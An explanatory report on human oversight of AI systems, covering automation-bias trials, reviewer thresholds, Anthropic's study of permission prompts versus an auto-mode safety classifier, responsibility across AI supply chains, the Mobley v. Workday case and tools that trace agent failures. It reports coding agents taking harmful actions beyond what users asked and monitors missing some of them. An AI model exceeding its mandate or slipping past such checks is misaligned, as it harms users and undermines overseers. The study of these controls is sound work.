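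The person reviewing a decision often doesn't see the relevant facts. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that nobody can reliably catch an agent's errors by reviewing its outputs alone, and that people need to supervise the agent while it works. A handler who reads only the refusal letter cannot know that the intake agent misread the date on an invoice. Other errors are hard to see in any single case. An experiment with physicians, *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, suggested that doctors may struggle to detect a malfunctioning system. Hospitals and developers may be better placed to detect it because they can track the system's results across many patients.

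Even specialists find it hard to recognise an error when an AI system has already suggested an answer. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan in which 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. For half of the doctors, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. That group's diagnostic accuracy averaged 73.3 per cent, compared with 84.9 per cent for the others, and the adjusted difference was 14 percentage points. These scores cover all six cases, so the loss on the three flawed ones was probably larger.

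Experience only partly protects reviewers from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones. The suggestions were simulated, and the first ten were always right, which gave the readers a reason to trust the rest.

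A randomised cardiology trial had a better result. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists worked with a model called AMIE and found clinically significant invented facts in 6.5 per cent of its responses. The researchers report that the cardiologists identified most of the inventions, and that model and doctor together made fewer errors overall. The cardiologists reported the 6.5 per cent themselves, so it may leave out inventions they overlooked. Many of those they found were mild, such as an assumption about the patient's sex.

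It is easier to calculate how much time reviewers need than to provide it. The insurer would need about ten handlers instead of 100 if they spent one minute on each claim instead of ten, but nobody can compare photographs, invoices and policy wording in a minute. Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, says in Hindi's *Green: Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?* (2025) that overseers often have tight schedules and many cases. A system's accuracy is also a poor guide to how much reviewing it needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, people had to review 39.2 per cent of one system's work and 29.6 per cent of the other's. At the insurer, that difference in review rates would mean 9,600 more claims to review each month, or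 1,600 more hours of work at ten minutes each.

People who have the authority to overrule an AI tool may still find it hard to do so. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) examines a public register entry for Avola, a tool that makes recommendations to caseworkers in public administration. According to the entry, the caseworker has the final say. A participant from a civil-society organisation pointed out that it does not show the conditions in which caseworkers decide. They may be short of time, and if they depart from a recommendation, they may have to write a justification, which quality-assurance staff then check. This was one person's concern, not a measurement, but it is plausible because agreeing with the tool takes much less effort than disagreeing. The caseworker may also get the blame for an error that she had little chance of stopping.

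Even people who are free to intervene often don't. Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors, according to PCMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. The doctors could change anything before sending, but they sent 35 to 45 per cent of the faulty drafts unedited, according to epocrates' summary of the results. Three-quarters of them considered the drafts safe. A doctor who sends a faulty draft may have missed the error, or may have had a doubt but thought it too slight to act on, and these problems need different remedies.

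### Hits, false alarms and the decision threshold

Signal detection theory separates the ability to recognise an error from the willingness to act on a suspicion. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people who oversee AI. Like the insurer's monitor, a person has a hit rate H (the share of errors stopped) and a false-alarm rate FA (the share of correct outputs wrongly stopped or changed). From these two rates, researchers calculate

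d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(FA)

c = −½ [Φ⁻¹(H) + Φ⁻¹(FA)]

where Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. Sensitivity, d′, measures how well the person distinguishes errors from correct outputs. The decision threshold, c, measures how much evidence the person wants before intervening. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which uses these formulas to design tests of how well people check AI-assisted work, warns that scoring only hits rewards suspicion. A handler who stopped every claim would have a perfect hit rate.

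Reviewers' threshold for intervening can matter as much as their ability to detect errors. If the insurer's handlers reviewed all 100,000 claims with a sensitivity of 2 and a neutral threshold (c = 0), they would stop 84 of the 100 serious errors, but also about 15,900 correct decisions. With the same sensitivity and a strict threshold (c = 2), they would stop only about 135 correct decisions, but would catch just 16 of the errors.

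An AI recommendation can change how much evidence people consider sufficient for a decision, and therefore which errors they make. According to *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), people who see a recommendation tend to confuse judging it with judging the case, and the amount of evidence they require depends on whether the two judgments match. A test that reports only overall accuracy could miss this effect.

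Rare errors push the threshold up, even for someone who reasons perfectly. To keep total costs as low as possible, a handler should intervene only if the evidence is at least

((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a missed error)

times as likely when the decision is wrong as when it is right. At the insurer p, the share of decisions that are wrong, is 0.001, so the first factor is 999. If a missed error costs 50 times as much as a needless interruption, the evidence must be about 20 times as likely under a wrong decision. A handler with a sensitivity of 2 who followed this rule exactly would stop 31 of the 100 errors and interrupt about 620 correct decisions. Telling this handler to be more careful would not help, because the missed errors look too much like good decisions.

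*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found the same pattern in experiments with people who label data. When 10 per cent of the items were targets, people missed 51.1 per cent of the targets on average. As targets became more common, misses fell and false alarms rose. Combining several people's judgements reduced most kinds of error, but not the misses when only 10 per cent of items were targets, because pooling reinforces a mistake that most people make. The insurer's errors are a hundred times rarer than those targets, so adding a second and third handler to each claim may catch fewer errors than expected. Gaube and colleagues add that people are poorly suited to long periods of passive watching, so their sensitivity may fall as well.

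### Permission prompts in a coding agent

The largest recent test of human approval comes from Anthropic, whose coding agent, Claude Code, writes software and runs commands on a developer's computer. In manual mode, it asks the developer to approve commands before running them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of these prompts. Most commands are harmless, so a careful user would also approve nearly all of them, and the high approval rate does not prove that users are careless.

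Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to see how people respond to a dangerous command. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 per cent. An automated classifier, the core of Anthropic's auto mode, blocked 937 of them, or 89 per cent.

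The testers blocked only six of the 116 commands that got past the classifier, or about 5 per cent, and they approved 800 that it blocked. Having both check every command would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943.

Testers blocked about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate did not change. This looks like approval fatigue, in which people stop reading a question they are asked repeatedly. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people rather than tracking the same person over time. Anthropic also does not give a false-alarm rate for the study, so readers cannot tell whether the later testers had become worse at spotting danger or more reluctant to refuse.

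Anthropic used these results to justify making auto mode the default for new sessions on several of its plans from 14 August 2026. The company does not explain how it chose the dangerous commands, and the gap would have been wider if it happened to choose ones that the classifier could easily catch. The testers were also not risking their own projects, which may have made them less careful than real developers. Even so, these weaknesses would have to be severe to explain a difference of 75 percentage points.

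The classifier performed less well on real work. In an earlier post, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, it wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions but missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. An employee had refused each of the 52 actions or someone had flagged it later, so the sample leaves out actions that nobody noticed. In the same post, Anthropic called auto mode "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" on high-stakes infrastructure.

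Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, serious harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. This comparison is closer to evidence of effect than the experiment is. But Anthropic did not assign the modes at random, so differences between the users or their tasks could explain part of the gap. The harm grades also came from a model.

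### Green's critique and the replies to it

These results fit an older argument against relying on human checks. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies and found that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies require. Green also found that, by assuming people can, the policies make faulty or controversial algorithms seem acceptable and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm. This false reassurance may do more damage than the missed errors, since an agency might not have adopted the algorithm without it.

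Green doubts that training or better design would solve the problem, and proposes institutional oversight instead. An agency would have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that people can oversee it as planned. The public would then review that case before the agency could go ahead. Before relying on handlers to catch wrong refusals, the insurer would have to test whether they do.

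A trial in American child protection shows that people can work well with an algorithm. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) studied teams of social workers who decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. In a randomly selected portion of 4,681 cases, the teams could consult a score from 1 to 20 that predicted the child's risk of removal to foster care, but they kept full discretion. Children in these cases had 21 per cent fewer hospital admissions for injuries than children in the other cases, although the overall rate of investigation did not change. The workers did not simply follow the score. Notes from their discussions suggest that it drew their attention to other information, such as recent changes in a family's circumstances.

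The trial compared workers with and without the algorithm, which is a different comparison from the one in Green's critique, between algorithms with and without people. Grimon and Mills could not run the algorithm alone for legal and practical reasons, so they estimated how it would have performed and concluded that workers with the score probably did better. The job was also very different from approving prompts. Teams of about five discussed each family, knew details of the current allegation that the algorithm did not use, and sent about 30 per cent of reports for investigation. Green's critique is most convincing where a person approves a long stream of mostly correct outputs, and less so where people make the decision themselves and use the algorithm as one piece of evidence.

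Better interfaces are one possible remedy. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors assessed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, half of it deliberately wrong. Some of them also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating of its advice on each case. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The rating came from three other language models, so the benefit may have come more from the second opinion than from the display. In the experiment on malfunctioning diagnostic systems, a design that required doctors to make their own assessment did not improve their oversight.

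Organisations could also ask people for fewer, larger decisions. Claude Code users reject only 3 per cent of permission prompts but 39 per cent of the plans the agent presents for approval. Plans come up less often and are easier to judge against what the user wanted. But users may reject a plan out of preference, so the 39 per cent doesn't measure how many errors they catch. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer stories that Anthropic published to promote the feature, describes some engineers who leave routine commands to the classifier but return to manual approval for live systems or messages to other people. The insurer could likewise ask its handlers to approve only large refusals and changes to the assistant's rules.

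The evidence for training is mixed. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, a warning reduced how much bias non-experts picked up from an AI system in a simulated medical task. But the doctors in Pakistan still did worse with faulty advice after 20 hours of training. That trial had no untrained group, so the training may have helped somewhat. Training also has to continue, because people who rely on AI get less practice at the work they are supposed to check. Gaube and colleagues consider this a central dilemma of oversight.

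A fourth approach is automated first review, in which software selects cases for people to examine. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated this for SNAP, the US food assistance programme. When the AI flagged 60 per cent of detectable errors, 17 jurisdictions met the study's target by reviewing only flagged cases, and 25 met it by adding ordinary human review. When the AI flagged every detectable error, 21 met the target by reviewing only flagged cases, and 27 by adding ordinary review. The weaker detector with ordinary review therefore helped more jurisdictions meet the target than the stronger one alone, because the AI could not detect some kinds of error. These results depend on the study's assumptions, including that reviewers correct 80 per cent of the real errors they see, which is far more than Anthropic's testers managed.

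### Detection in ordinary work

Most of these detection rates come from tests in which errors were far more common than they usually are at work. The researchers planted errors in three of six cases, four of 18 messages or 12 of 40 mammograms, while the insurer's error rate is one claim in a thousand. The published figures may be too high if people miss more when errors are rare, or too low because professionals at work know their cases and have more to lose. Dhanorkar and colleagues note that controlled studies of oversight mostly use artificial checking tasks.

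Researchers still need to measure what share of serious errors overseers stop in ordinary work, and what share of correct decisions they wrongly change. Suppose an insurer has 100 handlers who each review 1,000 claims a month, including about one with a serious error. Estimating the share of errors that one handler catches to within ten percentage points would require about 96 errors, or about eight years of that handler's work. The insurer could get that many in a month by pooling all 100 handlers, but only if someone found the errors they had missed. Planting known errors would speed this up, but it would also make errors more common, which might change the behaviour the insurer wants to measure.

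It is also unclear how detection rates decline over time. The fall from 17 to 5 per cent in Anthropic's study happened within single sessions, among people doing an unfamiliar job. A handler's detection rate might fall over a shift, recover overnight and still get worse over a year as the handler comes to trust the assistant more. To find out, researchers would have to measure hits and false alarms for the same people at different hours and after several months, and check whether breaks or a change of task restore their performance.

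No one yet knows what workload keeps overseers effective. A handler with 400 claims a day has about a minute for each, while one who sees three alerts a week may lose the skill to judge them. To find out, researchers would have to vary the number and mix of cases per handler, then count the serious errors stopped per hour of review and subtract the harm from mistaken interventions.

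## Assigning responsibility when many parties and components contribute

When a handler approves a wrongful refusal, other people and companies have usually contributed to it. Suppose a family's pipe burst on 4 June, five weeks after their policy began, and the plumber wrote the date as 04/06. The old model read such dates correctly, but the provider installed a new one overnight, and it reads the date as 6 April, before the policy started. The intake agent passes on the wrong date. Given that date, the assessment agent correctly refuses the claim, because the loss seems to predate the cover. A handler with forty more refusals to check that afternoon approves the letter.

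### Four meanings of responsibility

If the family asks who is responsible, four different answers are correct, because the word has at least four meanings.

| Meaning | Question | Answer in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Whose job was it to prevent this? | The handler, who checks refusals before they go out |
| Accountability | Who must explain it, and to whom? | The insurer's claims director, to the family and the ombudsman |
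| Cause | What made it happen? | The provider's new model |
| Liability | Who bears the cost? | The integrator, under its contract with the insurer |

The integrator, the firm that built the intake agent around the provider's model, promised to cover the insurer's losses from misread documents. The insurer still has to pay for the family's repairs, which it owed from the start. The integrator covers only the extra costs, such as interest and staff time spent looking for other families with misread dates.

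The answers differ because each is determined by different things. The insurer assigns tasks through job descriptions and rotas, while laws and regulators determine who owes an explanation. The cause is a matter of fact, and liability depends on law and contracts. An insurer that pays another firm to check its refusals has transferred the task, but it still owes the family an explanation.

A task can also be assigned to nobody. Someone should have tested the new model on old claims before it handled live ones. The provider may have assumed that its customers would do this, but the insurer did not know there was anything to test.

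### Many hands, crumple zones and supply chains

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described the problem of "many hands" in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). We usually blame a person who both caused a harm and was at fault. When a large group builds and runs a computer system, there may be nobody who meets both conditions, even though people could have prevented the harm. One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Software faults, missing hardware safeguards and a poor response to early reports all contributed. Nissenbaum worried that people would have little reason to prevent such failures if nobody had to answer for them.

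Because the law can hold organisations liable, the family can claim against the insurer without knowing which employee or agent made the mistake, but compensation can leave the cause in place. The insurer could pay every family that complains and go on misreading dates, as long as that costs less than finding the fault. Nissenbaum argued for keeping accountability separate from liability, so that compensation does not replace an explanation of how the harm happened.

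When many people and components contribute to a failure, blame may fall on nobody or on the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compared the human operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and its makers. Elish discussed Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its speed sensors iced over, the autopilot disconnected and the pilots stalled the aircraft. Accounts of the crash focused on the pilots' errors, although years of automation had given them little practice at flying by hand in such conditions.

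But the pilots did make errors, and some operators are careless. A handler who approves letters without opening the files deserves some blame, and calling every such person a crumple zone would excuse negligence. Elish's argument allows for this, because it concerns blame that exceeds a person's control. The insurer could test for such blame by giving the same file to ten other handlers under the same time pressure. If eight of them approve the refusal, the first handler's mistake is better evidence of a problem with the job than of carelessness. Elish still worked from only a few well-known accidents, which cannot show how often operators take the blame for failures they could not have stopped.

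Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh extended the discussion to separate companies in *Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains* (2023). They described AI services as chains of firms linked by flows of data, in which each firm can see only part of the chain. They called the limit of what a firm can see the "accountability horizon". The insurer can see the integrator's prompts but not the provider's training data, and the provider cannot see the family's policy. Control is also uneven, since a large provider can change a service for thousands of customers at once, on terms it wrote.

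Carmakers also buy parts from long chains of suppliers, and they rely on ordinary contracts and product law to assign responsibility. The same approach works for some AI components, such as a model that the insurer downloads and runs itself, but it works less well for a hosted model. The insurer's provider changed the model overnight, and the insurer cannot inspect either version, whereas a carmaker can take a brake pad apart and the pad does not change after it has been tested. A big insurer might be able to negotiate for advance notice and a fixed version, but a small one probably has to accept the standard terms.

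### Settling it before something fails

Organisations try to avoid these disputes by assigning responsibility in advance. They usually start by naming an owner, one person who answers for a system's results. At the insurer, this might be the head of claims operations. The owner has to make sure that every task is assigned to someone, including tasks that would otherwise be left unassigned, such as testing a new model.

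Decision rights then set out what each person may do without asking. For the claims assistant, they might be:

- A handler may hold any single claim.
- The duty manager may send a whole category of refusals to handlers, at any hour.
- The owner may switch the assistant off or reject a new model version.
- Only the claims director may switch the assistant back on after a serious failure.

It makes sense to let more people stop the system than restart it, because an unnecessary pause usually does less damage than an unnoticed fault. There should also be an escalation path for when someone does not respond. For example, if the duty manager has not answered an alert within 30 minutes, it goes to the owner and then to an emergency contact at the provider. Each step needs a deputy in case the named person has left.

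The insurer cannot give orders to its suppliers, so it needs contract terms. A notice clause might require 30 days' warning of any model change, with both versions available during that time so staff can compare them. A logging clause might require the provider to record which version and settings handled each request, keep those records for two years and hand them over within five working days. Other clauses would settle who investigates a failure and who pays, often up to a fixed limit. A notice sent to the accounts department with the monthly invoice would meet the provider's obligation without making the insurer any safer, so notices should go to the system's owner, who can order a test and decide whether the change calls for a new review.

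There is little evidence that these arrangements work when something fails. Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi (2026), in *Governing at Machine Speed*, cite a report by the compliance firm Schellman in which 42 per cent of organisations gave authority over AI governance to a single role, often without the power to halt a deployment. In another survey they cite, half of the organisations could not produce a complete record of AI access within one business day. They also cite a review of 20 US federal agencies in which only five had comprehensive data on each of their AI uses, and an agency can hardly assign an owner to a system it has not recorded.

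These figures are second-hand, and such surveys depend on what organisations report about themselves. The Microsoft incident tickets are better evidence because they record what staff did. About one in seven of the generative AI incidents reported by people were first assigned to a team that could not resolve them. This shows how often the first assignment failed, but not how much harm the delay caused.

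### Mobley v. Workday

People harmed by an AI system usually have no contract with its supplier. *Mobley v. Workday*, a case in a federal court in California, tests whether they can still hold the supplier responsible. Workday sells personnel software that employers use to screen job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, says that he applied for more than 100 jobs through the software and that every employer rejected him. He applied for one job at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected within an hour. In 2023 he sued Workday, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability.

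Workday replied that it was a software vendor and that the employment laws did not cover it. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first complaint in January 2024 but let Mobley amend it, according to Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. Her ruling on the amended complaint, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), allowed the central claims to proceed. The federal laws define an "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer, so Lin held that a company can itself be liable if employers have delegated to it a task they traditionally do, such as rejecting applicants.

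At the hearing, Lin had asked Workday's lawyer about a hypothetical vendor that knowingly sells a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, without the employers who use it knowing. The lawyer accepted that an employer could be sued for intentional discrimination only if it knew what was happening. Lin reasoned that if the vendor could not be liable either, then apparently nobody would be. This is a legal example of the problem of many hands, and her solution was to make the vendor answerable too. The order also states that employers cannot avoid liability by delegating hiring to someone else.

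Lin also refused to treat software differently from people. Otherwise, an outside firm would have to obey discrimination laws when it rejected applicants by hand, but not when it sold a program that did the same thing. But she found that Workday was not an employment agency, because Mobley had not shown that it finds workers for employers, and she dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination. The surviving federal claims were that the screening had a disparate impact, meaning that it disadvantaged protected groups whether or not anyone intended it.

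A judge at this stage has to assume that the plaintiff's factual claims are true, so the ruling allows the suit against Workday without deciding whether it discriminated. In May 2025 Lin provisionally let other applicants over forty join the age claim. Two months later she included people whom Workday's HiredScore features had scored or ranked, although Workday argued that HiredScore was a separate product it had acquired later. In June 2026 she allowed claims under California law and the federal disability law to proceed, as Reuters reported in Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). Workday calls the allegations false and says its tools do not make hiring decisions.

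More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked Lin to break up that group and to refuse the wider class actions the plaintiffs want, according to *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of the two filings. She will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. As of early December 2026, no court has decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

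Workday's latest arguments are mostly about causation. The company argues that two different firms built the three features at issue, that each customer chooses whether to switch them on, and that recruiters make the decisions. It says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the people who joined the lawsuit. It adds that the plaintiffs describe the same rejections and silences from the 112 employers that had switched on one of the features as from nearly 500 that had not. These are one side's claims, but if they are right, thousands of people may be unable to show that the system they are suing over ever handled their applications. Their ability to show this may depend on what records Workday and the employers kept.

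The case concerns employment law, so it would not make the insurer's provider liable to the family with the burst pipe. But it shows that a supplier may have to defend a claim in court even if its contract describes it as only a vendor.

### Tracing a failure to an agent and a step

Engineers also need to find causes, if only to know what to repair. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, asked whether language models could do this for systems made of several agents. They collected 184 failures from 127 such systems, which had been trying to answer questions that required web searches and other tools. Three experts then marked the agent and the step that caused each failure. For agent i acting at step t, the test was

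Δ(i, t) = 1 if the run failed, and would have succeeded had that action been correct

Δ(i, t) = 0 otherwise

If several steps passed this test, the earliest one counted as the cause. Labelling took each expert between 23 and 31 hours, or about 27 minutes per failure, and the experts were unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their labels. At that rate, tracing the insurer's 100 monthly errors would take about 46 hours, not including the time needed to find them.

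The researchers gave language models each log all at once, gave it step by step, or repeatedly asked which half contained the mistake. The best results on this dataset, Who&When, were 53.5 per cent for naming the right agent and 14.2 per cent for naming the right step.

Part of the difficulty was that the logs contained the agents' outputs but not their inputs. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, estimated that this gap kept developers from reliably finding the cause in at least 21 per cent of the Who&When cases. They built a dataset, TraceElephant, with full traces of 220 failures from three systems. A model that could search these traces named the right agent in 65.9 per cent of cases and the right step in 30.3 per cent. With the outputs alone, it named the right agent in about 54 per cent and the right step in about 17 per cent. Letting the model rerun the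 system from a suspect step raised the figure for steps to 33.3 per cent.

Those figures assume the tool is given the correct answer to the task. Without that answer, the same method identified the right agent in 59.1 per cent of cases and the right step in 26.1 per cent. The insurer is closer to the second situation when a family first complains and nobody has yet reread the claim.

Experts don't fully agree on the causes either. On their first, independent attempt at TraceElephant, the annotators' agreement was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step. The measure, Krippendorff's alpha, is

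α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The annotators then settled the uncertain cases by discussion. A tool that scored 100 per cent would therefore be matching what a few experts eventually agreed on, which in the hardest cases may not be the only reasonable answer.

Results improved during 2026. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer commercial models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5, on Who&When. The models identified the right step in 43 to 52 per cent of short logs, which averaged nine steps, and in 25 to 39 per cent of long logs, which averaged 29. On the long logs, the best model for identifying the right agent did so 82 per cent of the time. The percentages for long logs are all multiples of one twenty-eighth,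 which suggests that the test used only 28 of them. If so, the top score of 39 per cent represents 11 correct answers, and the true rate could be between about 24 and 58 per cent.

The same researchers found that small models contain more information about a failure than their answers show. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to identify the faulty step. For Qwen 7B, the probe found the right step in 48 per cent of short logs, while asking the model directly succeeded at most 14 per cent of the time. The insurer could not use this method because the provider hosts its model.

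Adding structure to the search also helps. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes AgentScope, a tool that turns a log into a graph of linked steps and checks it for ten kinds of failure, such as stopping too early or calling the wrong tool. AgentScope then picks the failure that best explains the bad outcome. Depending on the underlying model, it found the right step in 25 to 78 per cent of the short Who&When logs but in only 22 to 34 per cent of the long ones.

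Yeh, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success*, question whether a failure can always be traced to a single step. Several errors may combine to make a task fail, so correcting any one of them might not be enough. Annotators also cannot see what would have happened after a correction, since they have no perfect replacement action and cannot rerun the steps that followed. Yeh and colleagues instead mark every uncorrected error that contributed to the failure. Their tool learns the pattern of successful runs from only 100 examples and flags the steps in a failed run that depart from it. It outperformed prompted language models and ran at least 200 times faster. However, an unusual step is not necessarily wrong, and the tool may miss errors that look normal, such as when a model misreads dates in the same fluent way every time.

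The insurer's assistant has three agents and probably produces short logs, so the better figures apply. Even if a tool identified the right agent two times in three, it would attribute about 33 of the 100 monthly errors to the wrong one. It could still help an engineer, who would know to check the intake agent first if the tool suddenly began to point to it after a model change. But it would be a poor basis for billing the integrator for each misread document.

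### What a trace has to contain

TraceElephant gives the most direct evidence on which records matter. For each run, the researchers stored the task, the agents' instructions and tools, and the design of the system. For each step, they stored which agent acted, everything it received, what it produced and every tool call with its result. They then repeated the test with parts of this record removed. The share of steps that the tool named correctly fell from 30 per cent to 19 per cent without the inputs, and to 23 per cent without the information about the system as a whole. For the family's claim, a trace that includes inputs would show the intake agent receiving "04/06" and returning 6 April, while a log of outputs would show only a wrong date, which could have come from the plumber.

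Finding the faulty step is not the only reason to keep a trace. Solozobov (2026), in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, distinguishes a record that lets someone replay a decision from one that lets someone judge whether it was appropriate. His proposed record has six parts:

- the context of the decision
- its logic, including the model version
- its links to other systems
- signs of its quality
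- any human override
- its timing

Replaying the family's claim would produce the same refusal. To judge that refusal, an investigator would also need to know what the handler could see on the screen and whether the handler could have overruled the decision. But Solozobov accepts that a trace cannot show whether a human check was substantive or a formality.

He estimates that a system of fixed rules produces five of the six parts almost automatically, while a system of AI agents cannot fully supply any of them as the scheme stands. Agents divide a decision among themselves, the evidence ends up in several companies' logs, and each handover makes it less clear who was responsible. He argues from how such systems are built, without field data, and the score of zero seems harsh for an assistant with three agents and a single operator. The worry about scattered logs does apply to the insurer,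 because it can record only the version name that the provider reports, and that name may stay the same when the underlying model changes.

Even complete logs are hard to use if every supplier has its own format. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) reports that raw agent logs are unstructured and lack a standard, although some companies have begun to adopt shared conventions from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for recording what software does. It adds that the record of one long task can exceed 100,000 tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes, and that most of it is irrelevant to any given failure. Finding the relevant line is harder than storing the text, which is cheap. At roughly four characters a token, even 100,000 claims of that length a month would fill about 40 gigabytes.

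### Why the cause does not settle who answers

Even with a perfect trace and a perfect tool, the result would depend on what counts as a cause. Who&When counts the earliest decisive error as the cause, which places the cause of the family's refusal with the intake agent. TraceElephant instead assigns the failure to a later component if that component had the job of catching the error and missed it, because the system could still have recovered until then. In the paper's example, an agent invents a fact, a verifier two steps later misses it, and the verifier is at fault.

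If that rule were applied to people as well as software, it would put the fault on the handler who approved the letter. The rule makes sense for engineers because a better check at that point would catch other errors too. But using it to decide who should answer for the error would build Elish's crumple zone into the software, since the handler had only a minute or so for the file, and people in that position miss most serious errors. The rule also couldn't assign any fault to the manager who set the workload, because the manager does not appear in the trace.

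An analyst can also apply the rule only if someone has already decided whose job it was to check, so the finding about the cause already contains a judgement about responsibility. If the insurer rewrote the handler's job description to leave out checking dates, the fault would move back to the intake agent, even though nothing about the refusal had changed.

Neither rule would identify the provider, because the provider replaced the model before the first step of the trace. To test whether the replacement caused the refusal, the insurer would have to run the claim several times on both the old and new models. If the old model never refused it in twenty attempts and the new one refused it eighteen times, the replacement made the difference. That would not prove the provider did anything wrong. The new model might have cut the insurer's serious errors from 100 a month to 60 while getting this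 family's claim wrong. The provider's fault, if it had one, would be changing the model without warning, so that nobody had a chance to find the problem with dates.

Who should answer for a harm depends on who could have known about the risk, who had the power to reduce it and who had taken on the duty to do so. For the refusal the family received, this suggests that the insurer should answer for the handler's workload and the provider for the missing notice. Both can be accountable at once, but the family should not have to wait for them to agree. That is a good reason to make the insurer explain and pay first, then recover what it can from its suppliers.

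### Owners, traces and contracts in practice

Nobody seems to have measured whether systems are repaired faster when they have a named owner. A study should measure the time from the first sign of a problem to the first action that protects people, with and without an owner who has the power to stop the system. At 80 wrongful refusals a month, an owner who acted three days sooner would spare about eight families a wrongful refusal. Simply comparing organisations would be misleading, because those that name owners are probably better run in other ways too.

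Researchers need to know how much each kind of record in a trace helps investigators assign responsibility. TraceElephant's tests are a start, but they cover research systems working on benchmark tasks, and they measure whether a tool finds the faulty agent and step. A study of live systems should remove one kind of record at a time and measure the share of failures that investigators can still trace to the right party, including a supplier that changed something. It should also measure how many hours each investigation takes and how much personal data each kind of record exposes. An insurer could then decide whether the extra failures it could explain justify storing every photograph and medical letter.

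Companies rarely publish the terms they negotiate, so how their contracts divide these duties is mostly hidden. Researchers would need access to a sample of signed contracts to count how many require notice of model changes and how many give the deployer access to logs, and to record the limits on the supplier's liability. They would then need to follow real failures and measure how often suppliers gave notice, how many days the logs took to arrive and what share of the loss each party finally bore.

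## Reviewing a system before launch and after it changes

The cheapest time for the insurer to find the misread dates was before the new model handled a live claim. Review is an organisation's own decision about whether a system may launch, continue or change, and its purpose is to catch such errors early. The insurer made no such decision about the new model.

Whoever reviews a system must be able to refuse it. Suppose the head of claims operations tests a new model on 3,000 old claims, counts its mistakes, and files the counts with the model's version name. She has tested the model and documented the results, but it could still go live the next morning unless someone with the authority to refuse it reads the counts and decides whether to launch. In *Operational AI Deployment Assurance*, Alsayed (2026) argues that much AI governance stops at reporting, with dashboards that describe a system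 but no rule for which results should restrict or stop it. The paper proposes a set of readiness states that would trigger responses such as reassessment or escalation. Alsayed has ties to an assurance firm, and the paper gives no evidence that the design prevents harm.

### From intake to expiry

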